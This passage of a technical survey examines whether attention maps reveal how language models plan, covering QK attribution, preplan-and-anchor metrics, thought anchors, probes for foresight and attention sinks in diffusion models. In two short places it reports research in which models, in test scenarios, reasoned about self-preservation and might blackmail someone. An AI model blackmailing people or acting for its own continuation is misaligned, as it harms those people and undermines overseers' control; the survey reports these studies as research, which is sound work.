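A model has hundreds of heads, so researchers also need to know which scores are worth explaining. Kamath and colleagues compute a head loading for each link between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next. The loading is the product of the strengths of the two features, how strongly the head's OV circuit turns one into the other, and the attention weight. A head with a large weight has a small loading if it copies nothing relevant to that link.

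Anthropic's earlier diagrams of how features influence one another treated attention weights as fixed, so they did not explain why a model attended to a particular word. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier diagram showed only that the model wrote "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally" earlier in the text.

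Kamath and colleagues used head loadings and QK attribution to separate two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads match features for a first name with features for a title, attend to the preceding "Aunt", and record at "Sally" that this is the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. "Sally" fits both, so the heads attend to it and copy it.

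To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues picked the heads with high loadings, about 3% to 10% of all heads. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from the computation of those heads' attention scores, and left the values that the heads could copy unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is strong evidence that these features directed the attention and that the attention affected the output. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, so the other heads had probably been compensating.

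In the multiple-choice example, the question is when the Second World War ended, and the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". Here too, the earlier diagram showed little more than attention to "B". QK attribution showed that the heads were responding to "correct answer" features at the tokens of option B. These heads favour correct answers to some extent in any text, and more strongly when the text requires a multiple-choice answer.

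Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C. The model's answer changed in response, as the proposed mechanism predicts. They could only partly explain how the model had recognized 1945 as correct. The features there seemed to combine the date with the question about the end of the war, but the researchers could not trace the rest because the autoencoders had missed parts of it.

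In another case, the attention weights distinguished a true statement from a false one. When a user asked whether a banana is yellow, certain heads attended from "yellow" to "banana". When the colour was red, a different set of heads attended from "red" to "banana". Kamath and colleagues replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both sets. Attention moved from the first set to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved similarly when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23. Someone who knew what these heads did could learn something from their heatmaps, but that knowledge came from the features and the interventions.

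QK attribution depends on how well the autoencoders describe the model. Many current models also add positional information while computing attention scores, so it is not in the residual stream that the autoencoders break down.

A more basic limit is that QK attribution explains attention scores, not the weights shown in a heatmap. The softmax normalises scores across positions, so each weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. In "The cat sat down", the score of "The" is 2 in both versions of the row for "sat", but its weight is 0.67 when the causal mask hides "down" and 0.24 when it does not. QK attribution would explain that score in the same way in both cases, although the weight is lower in the second because of the score of "down". Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including those that reduce a score, but for now someone has to look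 through them by hand to find the ones that determined the weights.

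## Reading planning from attention to text already written

Researchers also use attention weights to argue that a model plans. In an autoregressive model, the causal mask prevents attention to unwritten text, so the evidence has to come from attention back to text already written. If many later tokens attend to an earlier one, researchers may infer that the model wrote the earlier token to prepare for the later ones.

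Two different processes could produce that pattern. Suppose a model solving a word problem writes "Let x be the number of apples" and then attends to x in each of the next ten lines. It may have planned ahead, already representing those lines, or at least the method they follow, when it wrote "Let x". Or it may have begun in a common way and used x once it was there. The attention map looks the same in both cases because it records only what later positions attended to, not what the model represented earlier.

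### The preplan-and-anchor rhythm

*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses such maps to argue in detail that language models plan. The researchers had Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without instruction training, solve problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They then ran each problem and its finished solution through the model again to collect the attention maps.

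They ranked the attention heads by how far back each one attends on average. They then averaged the attention maps of the roughly 30% of heads with the shortest reach (local heads) and, separately, those of the roughly 30% with the longest reach (global heads). They computed one metric from each average map.

Windowed average attention distance (WAAD) measures how far back the local heads attend from position t:

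WAAD(t) = Σ A_local(t, s) × min(t − s, W)

The sum runs over all positions s up to t, A_local(t, s) is the average weight that t gives to s, and W caps the distance at 10 tokens. In this invented row, position 40 attends to three earlier positions:

| Position attended to | 15 | 38 | 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from position 40 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Distance | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance after the cap | 10 | 2 | 1 |

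WAAD is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.1. If position 41 gives 0.9 of its attention to position 40 and 0.1 to position 39, its WAAD is 1.1.

Future attention influence (FAI) measures how much attention a position s receives from later positions in the global heads:

FAI(s) = average of A_global(t, s) over later positions t

If three later positions attend to position 41 with weights of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.06, its FAI is the average, 0.06. Li and colleagues averaged over the rest of the solution for their analysis, but only over positions 10 to 100 tokens later for their training experiments.

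WAAD is high at the start of a phrase and drops inside it. After "by the", for example, the model needs only the neighbouring words to predict "way". FAI identifies a few tokens that later tokens keep attending to, often intermediate results or decisions. Li and colleagues interpret the two metrics together as a rhythm in which the model attends to distant context to write an introductory "preplan" token and, at the same position or just after it, writes an "anchor" token that organizes the reasoning to come.

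Across 70 problems, 52.5% of the FAI peaks in Qwen coincided with a WAAD peak or came just after one, compared with 36.9% when the researchers shuffled the positions of the peaks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 40.2% and 30.0%. The two kinds of peak do tend to occur together, but nearly half of the anchors in Qwen and most of those in Llama had no preplan token at or just before them.

Neither metric shows that the model planned. A high WAAD means that the local heads attended to more distant text, which a model would also do to keep a name or a number consistent. The model was less certain of its next word at WAAD peaks (average entropy of 0.36, against 0.24 over all tokens), but such uncertainty is normal at the start of a phrase, where many continuations are possible. FAI averages raw weights, so it ignores the length of the value vectors and can be high for an attention sink. Li and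 colleagues did find heavy attention to commas, full stops and line breaks, and suggest the model gathers and passes on information there.

A model computes the attention row at a token's position only after that token is in the text, and uses the row to predict the next token. If the rows in the WAAD formula follow that convention, the long-range attention at a preplan token's position could not have helped choose that token, though it could have helped choose the anchor that followed.

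### What a token swap tests

Besides examining the maps, Li and colleagues tested how changing one token affected the text after it. At a chosen position, they forced the model to write another of its most probable tokens and let it continue, always taking the most probable next token. They compared the new continuation with the original by Jaccard similarity, the number of content words that occur in both divided by the number that occur in either. If two continuations use 10 different content words between them and share 6, the similarity is 0.6.

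Over 70 problems, the average similarity was 0.534 after a swap at a high-FAI position and 0.631 after a swap at a low-FAI position. The high-FAI swap changed the continuation more in 87.14% of trials. FAI therefore predicts, better than chance and fairly consistently, where swapping a token will change the continuation more.

In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the task is to find how much he spends on yogurt in 30 days. The original solution begins "To determine how much Terry spends", works out a price of $1.25 per yogurt and arrives at $75. The word "much" has a high FAI. When the researchers replaced it with "many", the model counted 15 sets of four yogurts and still arrived at $75, with a similarity of 0.383. When they replaced it with "long", the model made up a budget of $50, calculated how many days it would last and answered 20 days. Changing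 "over 30 days" to "in 30 days" did not alter the rest of the solution.

The meanings of the words can explain these examples without reference to attention. "How long" begins a different question from "how much", whereas "in 30 days" and "over 30 days" mean the same thing. Swapping a token also changes everything that any head in any layer can copy from that position, so it does not isolate the effect of the attention weights. To test the weights, one would leave "much" in place, block later attention to it in the global heads, and see whether the continuation changes.

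The comparison also needs closer controls. Li and colleagues do not describe matching the high-FAI and low-FAI positions for how certain the model was or how much of the solution was left. Where a model is nearly certain of its next word, its second choice may be a poor fit, and the model may carry on as before. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with whole sentences. In scenarios where a model might blackmail someone, handwritten sentences inserted into its reasoning had little effect on the decision, while sentences of similar meaning that the model had produced itself at that point had much larger effects.

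A change in wording does not always change the reasoning, either. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a solution changes the probability that the model reaches its final answer. They restarted the model 50 times from each step and counted a step as consequential if it was very likely to have changed that probability by more than 10 percentage points. Qwen3 models' solutions to hard competition problems almost always had at least one consequential step, while their solutions to GSM8K problems had one less often. Many swaps on GSM8K may therefore change how the model reaches the answer without changing the answer itself, as "many" did.

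The swap test doesn't distinguish planning ahead from reusing text already written. If the text after "many" differs from the text after "much", the later text depends on that word. A model that doesn't plan beyond the next token would show the same dependence, because it also continues from the existing text. A model with a settled plan might be expected to return to it after an unexpected word, though it could also revise the plan. Li and colleagues go too far when they conclude that FAI reflects a capacity that "causally governs the model's planning and execution rhythm".

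### Whether a training gain supports the interpretation

Most of the study uses the metrics to train models. In GRPO, the standard method, a model writes several solutions to a problem and a checker marks each as right or wrong. Every token in a solution receives the same credit or blame. Li and colleagues multiplied the credit by 1.5 for selected tokens. The local version selects tokens where WAAD changes sharply, and the global version selects the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI. The coupled version combines the two and moves some credit from an anchor back to its preplan token.

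They compared these with two controls. One gave the extra credit to random tokens, and the other gave it to tokens where the model was uncertain. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Countdown asks for a sum that reaches a target number, CrossThink-QA has questions from many subjects, and ZebraLogic has logic puzzles. The last two columns are averages over five maths benchmarks for Qwen3 base models of two sizes.

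| Tokens with extra credit | Countdown | CrossThink-QA | ZebraLogic | Maths, 4B | Maths, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 52.6 | 48.0 | 83.9 | 37.1 | 39.4 |
| Random | 55.0 | 47.8 | 89.3 | 37.1 | 39.6 |
| Uncertain | 57.7 | 48.0 | 90.3 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| Local | 59.9 | 50.0 | 91.4 | 38.6 | 41.3 |
| Global | 60.4 | 49.6 | 93.2 | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| Coupled | 63.1 | 50.1 | 93.5 | 39.2 | 43.2 |

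The attention-based versions beat both controls in every column, but the share of the gain that comes from the attention signal varies widely. On ZebraLogic, which Li and colleagues present as a test of long-range planning, the coupled version gained 9.6 points, while giving extra credit to random tokens gained 5.4 and giving it to uncertain tokens gained 6.4. On the maths benchmarks, random credit gained almost nothing, so the choice of tokens clearly mattered. Giving the extra credit to the 40% of tokens with the lowest FAI cut the 8B model's maths average from 39.4 to 33.1, which is further evidence that FAI carries useful information.

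Whether the gain comes from the rhythm is less clear. With the 4B model, the coupled version reached 39.2 when it used attention maps from the middle third of the layers. With maps from the top third, the bottom third or all layers, it reached 36.4, 36.6 and 35.1, all below plain GRPO at 37.1. But the link between WAAD peaks and FAI peaks was weakest in the middle layers, at 26% above chance, compared with 60% in the top layers and 37% in the bottom ones. If the rhythm made the training work, the layers that show it best should be the most useful. The choice of heads also mattered, since averaging over all heads gave 36.5, again below GRPO.

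A training gain shows that the selected tokens are good places to assign credit. This could be simply because they are often results and decisions, where a change affects much of what follows. The gain could occur even if the model had not planned these tokens and later attention to them had no effect on its output. Similarly, Wiegreffe and Pinter's frozen attention weights helped a simpler model without showing how the original model had used them.

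Li and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. They say they do not treat attention maps as unbiased explanations or as a complete causal account of reasoning. They use the metrics to locate influential positions, and they call the rhythm a regularity that helps to assign credit. The swap test and the maths results support that narrower claim well, and the coupled version also improved average results for three Llama-based models and two smaller Qwen3 models. But Li and colleagues could make the narrower claim without the word "preplan".

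### Thought anchors and receiver heads

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) studied sentences instead of tokens and compared attention with two kinds of intervention. Its main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model (one trained to write out long reasoning before it answers). The paper used 10 competition maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. A language model labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, calculating or recalling a fact.

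The researchers looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the weights between every pair of sentences, then averaged the attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They scored each head by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values stand far above the rest, and called the heads with the highest scores receiver heads. These heads mostly attended to the same sentences. They gave the most attention to planning, expressions of doubt (including changes of direction) and checks of earlier work, and little to calculations.

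Bogdan and colleagues measured each sentence's influence on the final answer by resampling. They restarted the model 100 times just before the sentence and 100 times just after it. From the first set, they kept only the runs in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning, then compared the final answers of the two sets. By this measure, sentences expressing plans or doubt had more influence than sentences containing calculations.

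The third method was attention suppression, a form of knockout. The researchers blocked all attention from later text to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The rest of the text stayed fixed, so the change measures the direct effect of one sentence on another.

All three methods point to some of the same sentences, but the rankings agree only weakly:

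| Measures compared | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver heads and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

A correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The correlation between receiver heads and resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Bogdan and colleagues call it weak to moderate but consistent. They consider the correlations between suppression and resampling substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different kinds of influence and resampling is noisy. That is a fair defence of using both interventions, but a bright column in a receiver head's map is still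 not good evidence of a particular sentence's influence. Sentences that check earlier work, for instance, received a lot of attention from receiver heads but had little influence on the answer under resampling.

A sentence's type is a weak guide too. In one solution Du and colleagues examined, two sentences suggested that the model might have made an error. The first left the probability of the final answer unchanged. The second identified a wrong sign in a point's coordinates and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. Calculations were among the steps most often consequential in their reasoning model's correct solutions, whereas *Thought Anchors* did not find this.

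When Bogdan and colleagues also disabled the top 512 receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in the model, accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64.1% to 27.7%. It fell to 37.3% when they disabled the same number of other heads in each layer, though the two sets overlapped somewhat in late layers. That difference is statistically significant, but the results were closer with 256 heads disabled, at 48.8% without the receiver heads and 52.7% without the others. The receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads. But disabling them removes everything they do, so the experiment can't show that accuracy depended on their attention to planning sentences.

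Position in the text also affects receiver scores. Early sentences compete with fewer others for attention, while late ones are closer on average to the sentences that attend to them. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this and report that exploratory checks found no sign that it overturns their results. Their best argument for using attention is that receiver scores need no extra runs of the model, whereas resampling needs hundreds. Even weakly informative scores may therefore help researchers decide where to look.

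Attention could be a better guide if the right heads are chosen. *ATTNPO* (2026) tested whether heads attend more to essential steps than to redundant ones while a model writes its final solution. Most heads did no better than chance, but a few in the middle and late layers did better. Removing the 30% of steps that the best head attended to most made the model less likely to solve hard competition problems, while removing the 30% it attended to least had little effect. Because this attention came from the final solution, the result is evidence that the model reuses earlier steps.

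### When a plan takes shape

One solution in *Thought Anchors* shows how a plan can guide a text without hidden foresight. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrives at 20. The right answer is 19, because the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary and the leading zero does not count. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching 19 rises sharply.

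Bogdan and colleagues print five other sentences that the model wrote when they restarted it at this point. Two of the five led to the right answer. The model had apparently not settled on the successful method beforehand. After it wrote the proposal, later sentences carried the proposal out, and receiver heads attended to key steps along the way. This counts as planning in the explicit sense that Maar and colleagues define, because the plan is in the text, where anyone can read it without an attention map.

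Other plans are harder to remove. Macar and colleagues deleted sentences from models' reasoning in the blackmail scenario, restarting the models and repeating the deletion until each sentence's content no longer came back. Statements about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Important planning statements often returned, and eliminating them had a large effect.

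If a plan keeps coming back, something earlier already favours it. This is closer to foresight than anything in an attention map, but it does not show that the model represented the plan in advance, because the situation in the prompt might lead the model to the same idea each time.

### Looking for later steps inside the model

A direct test of foresight has to examine the model before the later text exists. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test whether a model encodes the importance of a reasoning step. They called a step important if the model could no longer reach the right answer by a natural route without it, and trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes used only the model's internal vectors at the step itself, which later text cannot affect because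 of the causal mask.

The probes were right at least 80% of the time in five models, compared with 50% for guessing. A strong language model that read the text was right at most 60% of the time. Superficial features such as the length and position of a step were much less accurate predictors than the probes, even when combined. Probes on an untrained network were also less accurate, but better than chance.

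So a model's internal vectors contain information about whether a step will be needed. But the probes worked just as well on the vectors of a different model that had only read the solution, so the signal is not specific to the model that wrote the step and need not reflect that model's intentions. A competent reader can often tell that "the total distance is 120 km" will be needed later without knowing what the next sentence will be. Nikankin and colleagues probed for each step's importance, not for the content of later steps, and did not change the signal to see whether the later text changed.

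*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) looked for the content of later steps in two older models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B. The researchers trained both models on Blocksworld, a task that involves moving coloured blocks one at a time from a starting arrangement to a goal. The trained models produced complete correct plans for 61% and 63% of the hardest problems. These had six blocks and needed six steps, counting picking up a block and putting it down as separate steps. The analysis used 400 problems that the models had solved.

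Men and colleagues multiplied attention weights by their gradients, much as Chefer and colleagues do, to see which text influenced each choice. The goal and the most recent moves scored high at every step. At step 5, for example, steps 3 and 4 scored higher than steps 1 and 2. A model that doesn't plan ahead could also produce this pattern by comparing the goal with the current arrangement and choosing one move at a time.

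Men and colleagues also set the keys of all the colours named in earlier steps to zero, then restored them one step at a time. Restoring step 2 raised the probability of the right choice at step 6 by 0.24. This shows that the model reused step 2 when it reached step 6. They take it as causal proof that the model looks ahead, but knowing which blocks have already moved helps to choose the next one, even if the model chose step 2 without considering step 6.

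Setting a token's key to zero doesn't fully hide the token, either. Its attention score becomes zero, but the softmax still gives that score some weight. In the earlier example of "The cat sat down", the scores in the row for "sat" were 2, 1 and 0. Setting the key for "The" to zero would lower its score from 2 to 0, but its weight would only fall from 0.67 to 0.21.

Men and colleagues' probes are better evidence of foresight. A probe trained on internal vectors from the first step predicted the block in the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51. With six colours, random guessing would be right about one time in six. Accuracy rose as the model got closer to the step being predicted, and they conclude only that the models encode a few upcoming decisions "to some extent". The goal in the prompt may explain even this result, because the last move must complete one of the goal piles, which narrows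 down the answer. Decoding a later step also doesn't show whether the model used that information to choose the earlier ones.

Newer models can look further ahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) tested how many steps of a path through a graph models could work out in a single forward pass, with no training on the steps in between. Tiny transformers managed three steps, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B five after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 seven with a few examples in its prompt. The results are based on whether the models solved the task, not on a probe or an attention map. They show that a model can work through several steps internally when it has to, but not that it does so whenever it writes out its reasoning.

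*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models at the start of their written reasoning to see whether they represented how long that reasoning would be. On most tasks, the internal vectors predicted the length poorly. Prediction was better on two tasks, but in both the length of the reasoning followed from the length of the input, which a probe could detect even if the model had no plan. When the length depended on the path between two points in a graph, the probe could not rely on input length, and its predictions were poor. A similar control would help with the Blocksworld result. If a probe given only the goal piles could also predict the sixth block about half the time, the accuracy of 0.51 would not be evidence of foresight.

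## What attention maps show at masked positions in diffusion language models

Unlike an autoregressive model, a diffusion language model has no causal mask, so its attention maps can show large weights on positions to the right, where the rest of the answer will be. Whether the model could be using words it has not yet written depends on what those positions held when it computed the weights.

### Settled text and blank positions

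Suppose a diffusion model is writing a six-token answer to a 14-token question. After a few denoising steps, it has filled in "Terry", "spends" and "dollars", leaving one blank between "spends" and "dollars" and two at the end. The table shows an invented row of attention weights for the first blank.

| What the positions hold | Number of positions | Share of all positions | Total weight | Weight divided by share |
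|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 14 | 70% | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| "Terry spends" | 2 | 10% | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| The first blank itself | 1 | 5% | 0.10 | 2 |
| "dollars" | 1 | 5% | 0.20 | 4 |
| The two later blanks | 2 | 10% | 0.20 | 2 |

The positions on the right receive 0.40 of the weight, but half of that goes to "dollars", which is already in the text, so attending to it is ordinary use of context, just like attending to "spends". Only the other 0.20, on the two later blanks, goes to positions without text.

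To separate the two cases, a researcher has to record which positions the model had filled in at each step. If the model fills in one of the later blanks in the next step, the same column of the map then represents ordinary context instead of a blank, so a map averaged over all steps mixes the two cases.

The last column of the table corrects for length by dividing each total weight by the share of positions it covers. A long stretch of text receives a large total weight even if the model attends equally to everything, and at the start of generation most of the answer is one long stretch of blanks. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) found that ten autoregressive models gave more of their attention to a false claim in a question when they went on to answer wrongly. The difference remained among claims of equal length, and was statistically significant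 in nine of the ten models. The table's correction is cruder than comparing equal lengths, since it ignores the tendency of many heads to attend to nearby tokens.

### Copying from text on the right

Catruna and Radoi (2026) show in *Induction in Both Directions* how a large attention weight on a later position can come from plain copying. They trained small diffusion and autoregressive models, with attention layers but no feed-forward networks, to study induction, in which a model finds another place in the text with the same context and copies the token from there.

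Each test sequence consisted of 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens again. The researchers masked some tokens in one copy and measured how much the other copy helped the model restore them. In the two-layer diffusion models, the log probability of the correct token rose by 4.13 when the intact copy came first and by 4.07 when it came second. In both cases, the probability rose about sixtyfold on average. When the intact copy came second, an attention map would show a masked position attending to a position 256 tokens later that holds the token the model is about to predict. This would not be evidence of planning, because the tokens were random and the later copy was already in the input.

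The copying takes two steps. In the first layer, one head attends from the blank to the token on its left and another to the token on its right, and they record both neighbours at the blank. In the second layer, several induction heads attend to a token with the same neighbours and copy it. These heads gave 0.25 to 0.70 of their attention to the correct token, compared with about 0.03 for the next-best head.

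Ablation supports this account. In one model that scored 3.59, disabling the left-neighbour head lowered the score by 2.10, and disabling the right-neighbour head lowered it by 2.11. Catruna and Radoi also built sequences in which the left neighbour pointed to one answer and the right neighbour to another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and disabling either first-layer head shifted the prediction towards the answer the other head supported.

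These models are tiny, and larger ones may copy differently. Still, the experiment shows that a model can attend to a later word without planning if that word is already in the text.

The same caution applies to a claim about planning that rests on attribution instead of heatmaps. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared autoregressive models with diffusion models that other researchers had made from them by further training. For each task, they estimated how much every connection between components contributed to the output and kept the 1,000 strongest. They then measured what proportion of the connections kept for either model were kept for both, and how deep in the network the important components were.

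| Task | Overlap between Qwen2.5-7B and Dream | Average layer in Qwen2.5-7B | Average layer in Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |

Dream, the diffusion model derived from Qwen2.5-7B, still relied on some of the inherited connections for the name task, and disabling the shared ones cut its accuracy to 28.1%. On Countdown, it used almost entirely different connections, mostly in early layers. Kong and colleagues conclude that when a task requires global planning, diffusion models stop using the inherited pathways and move computation to early layers.

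This is better evidence about the computation than an attention map, because the scores estimate effects on the output. But the label "planning" depends on how the tasks were chosen. Kong and colleagues classed a task as global if seeing the later text made Dream more certain of a token. Filling a gap between two existing passages meets that condition, and it moved the computation to early layers, as Countdown did. The change in depth may therefore reflect the use of context on both sides. The number of denoising steps also differed. The name task used one step, while the other two used as many steps as there were tokens to write.

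### Counting the blanks

Copying explains attention to settled text on the right, but not attention to blanks. One simple reason to attend to blanks is to count them. Suppose a head spreads its attention equally over 100 positions, 60 of them blank, and one entry of the value vector is 1 at a blank and 0 elsewhere. The head's output then contains the average, 0.6, which is the fraction of positions that are still blank. The blanks received 60% of the attention, but this number contains no information about the words that would fill them.

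Catruna and Radoi found that diffusion models compute this fraction. After the first attention layer, a probe could recover it from the vector at a single position. When the researchers altered the vectors along the direction that encodes the fraction, the model's uncertainty about its predictions changed. The fraction is useful because it shows how far generation has progressed, and their models received no other signal of this.

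### Sinks that move between steps

Many large attention weights in diffusion models go to attention sinks. Autoregressive models also have sinks, but they usually stay at the first token. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) examined three models. LLaDA-8B was trained as a diffusion model from the start, Dream-7B began as an autoregressive model, and MMaDA-8B is a text-and-image model based on LLaDA.

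For each head and denoising step, they averaged the attention that token j receives from all S tokens in the sequence:

Ā(j) = (1/S) Σ A(i, j)

The sum runs over every position i that attends. A token is a sink if its average exceeds the mean of the other tokens' averages by more than a threshold ε. Rulli and colleagues set ε to 3, which excluded at least 96% of tokens. Since Ā(j) cannot exceed 1 as defined, the 3 presumably means three percentage points. In a sequence of 200 tokens, a sink would then need an average of about 0.035, seven times what it would get if attention were uniform.

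In LLaDA, sinks often formed on punctuation, white space and end-of-text tokens and lasted several steps before vanishing, though some lasted only one. In certain heads, masked positions attended to one sink and unmasked positions to another. MMaDA had fewer sinks, and most stayed in place.

Dream's sinks seem to follow position more than content, though they are the easiest to mistake for foresight. They often started at the rightmost blank, the end of the unwritten answer, and moved left as the model settled more tokens, regardless of which tokens were there. Rulli and colleagues think this happens because Dream was adapted from an autoregressive model, which may have left it with representations poorly suited to attention in both directions, so it relies on positional cues instead. They did not test this explanation.

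Mask tokens made up 36.6% of the sinks in LLaDA, 32.1% in Dream and 16.6% in MMaDA. These shares are less striking given how common mask tokens are. The models wrote 128 tokens in 128 steps, so on average about half of the answer was still masked. If the prompt was as long as the answer, roughly a quarter of all positions would have held a mask token.

Rulli and colleagues tested whether the sinks mattered by finding the strongest ones in each head at one step and blocking attention to them at the next. The table gives the proportion of problems solved. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

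| Test and number of sinks blocked | Dream-7B | LLaDA-8B | MMaDA-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| GSM8K, 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| GSM8K, 5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| GSM8K, 10 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| HumanEval, none | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| HumanEval, 1 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| HumanEval, 5 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
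| HumanEval, 10 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Blocking one sink destroyed the performance of Llama, an autoregressive model, but made little difference to the diffusion models. Rulli and colleagues report a loss below 1% for the diffusion models, although Dream's score on GSM8K fell by three points. They suggest that a diffusion model can postpone any tokens that the missing sink makes it less certain about and fill in others first.

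Blocking ten sinks lowered LLaDA's and MMaDA's GSM8K scores much more than blocking one. That result can't show what the masked positions contributed, because the ten sinks could include line breaks, parts of the prompt and other unmasked text. The small effect of blocking one sink is also hard to interpret, because a sink that has moved since the previous step isn't blocked, and another position may take over its role.

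Rulli and colleagues suggest that sinks near the end of the sequence might help with long reasoning and planning tasks, where a model could use "a reference anchor in the future". They say it is unclear what information the model stores in sinks at future positions, and they propose investigating this with the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into probabilities for words. If the logit lens gave a high probability to the word that later filled a masked position near the end, the vector there would contain a guess about future text, which an attention map cannot show.

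### Attention floating

In *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the same movement in LLaDA and Dream and proposed a function for it. They call it attention floating because the tokens that receive the most attention change between layers as well as between denoising steps. On one question, the most-attended position in the first layer was around 17 at the start, 34 after step 14 and 46 after step 26.

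Their definition of a floating token is nearly the same as Rulli and colleagues' definition of a sink, except that they first averaged the attention over all heads in a layer. Only 2.13% of floating tokens were mask tokens, while 61.09% were line breaks and 28.70% were end-of-text tokens. Studies of the same two models can therefore find that mask tokens make up a third of the prominent positions or almost none of them. Averaging may hide sinks that appear in only a few heads, and the thresholds and test texts may also have differed.

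Dai and colleagues propose that early layers attend to structural tokens such as line breaks to build a framework for the text, and that later layers attend more to content. Part of their evidence comes from splitting each attention score, before the softmax, into lengths and an angle:

score = |q| × |k| × cos θ

Here |q| and |k| are the lengths of the query and key, and θ is the angle between them. For a query of length 5, a key of length 10 with a cosine of 0.2 gives a score of 10, and so does a key of length 4 with a cosine of 0.5. In the middle layers, floating tokens scored high because of both the length and the direction of their keys. After about layer 20, their keys were shorter than other tokens' keys, so their remaining advantage came from direction alone, and other tokens' scores had risen.

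The researchers also scored heads by how often they attended to the relevant passage while the model wrote its answer. The high-scoring heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, as the proposal predicts. Both results describe where attention goes, but they do not show that a line break provides a framework or that the later layers would fail without one.

Dai and colleagues also credit attention floating for the way diffusion models use supplied documents. Retrieved passages raised LLaDA's average score over five sets of questions from 22.5 to 48.2 and Dream's from 26.2 to 39.4. The autoregressive models Llama and Qwen gained 7.4 and 9.6 points. The diffusion models were also less affected by irrelevant documents and by where the relevant one appeared.

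These are real differences in behaviour, but the models differ in training as well as attention patterns, and LLaDA started from the lowest score, which left it more room to improve. Dai and colleagues used a version of rollout to connect attention with behaviour. The strongest flow moved with the relevant document in LLaDA but stayed at the start of the text in Llama. Llama's result may reflect only its attention sink, since rollout ignores the value vectors. A better test would hold the floating tokens in place, or block attention to them, and see whether LLaDA lost its advantage.

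### Attention to settled text as a guide to word order

*Beyond Fully Random Masking* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more stable attention in Dream. In the final layer, averaged over all heads, most tokens attended to themselves, their neighbours and a small set of prominent tokens, and these targets stayed largely the same across denoising steps. This result and that of Rulli and colleagues can both be accurate, because Rulli and colleagues examined heads individually and found Dream's moving sinks mainly in early layers.

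When the model settles a token, Deng and colleagues add up the token's attention weights on positions that already hold text. They call the total the valid attention score. In the invented row at the start of this section, the first blank's weights are 0.35 on the question, 0.15 on "Terry spends" and 0.20 on "dollars", so its score is 0.70. The other 0.30 is on blanks.

They compared this score with how far the token's probability later fell from its value when the model settled on it. The probabilities of high-scoring tokens fell less. This suggests that a model does better when it relies on words already present rather than on blanks, which is nearly the opposite of planning through blank positions.

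But timing alone could produce much of this relationship. A token settled late has more text to attend to, so its score tends to be high, and it has fewer steps left in which its probability could fall. Comparing tokens settled at the same step would control for timing.

Deng and colleagues' decoding experiment does not have this weakness. At each step, they took the blanks where the model's best guess had a probability above 0.9 and filled either the one with the most probable guess or the one with the highest valid attention score. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, for three answer lengths.

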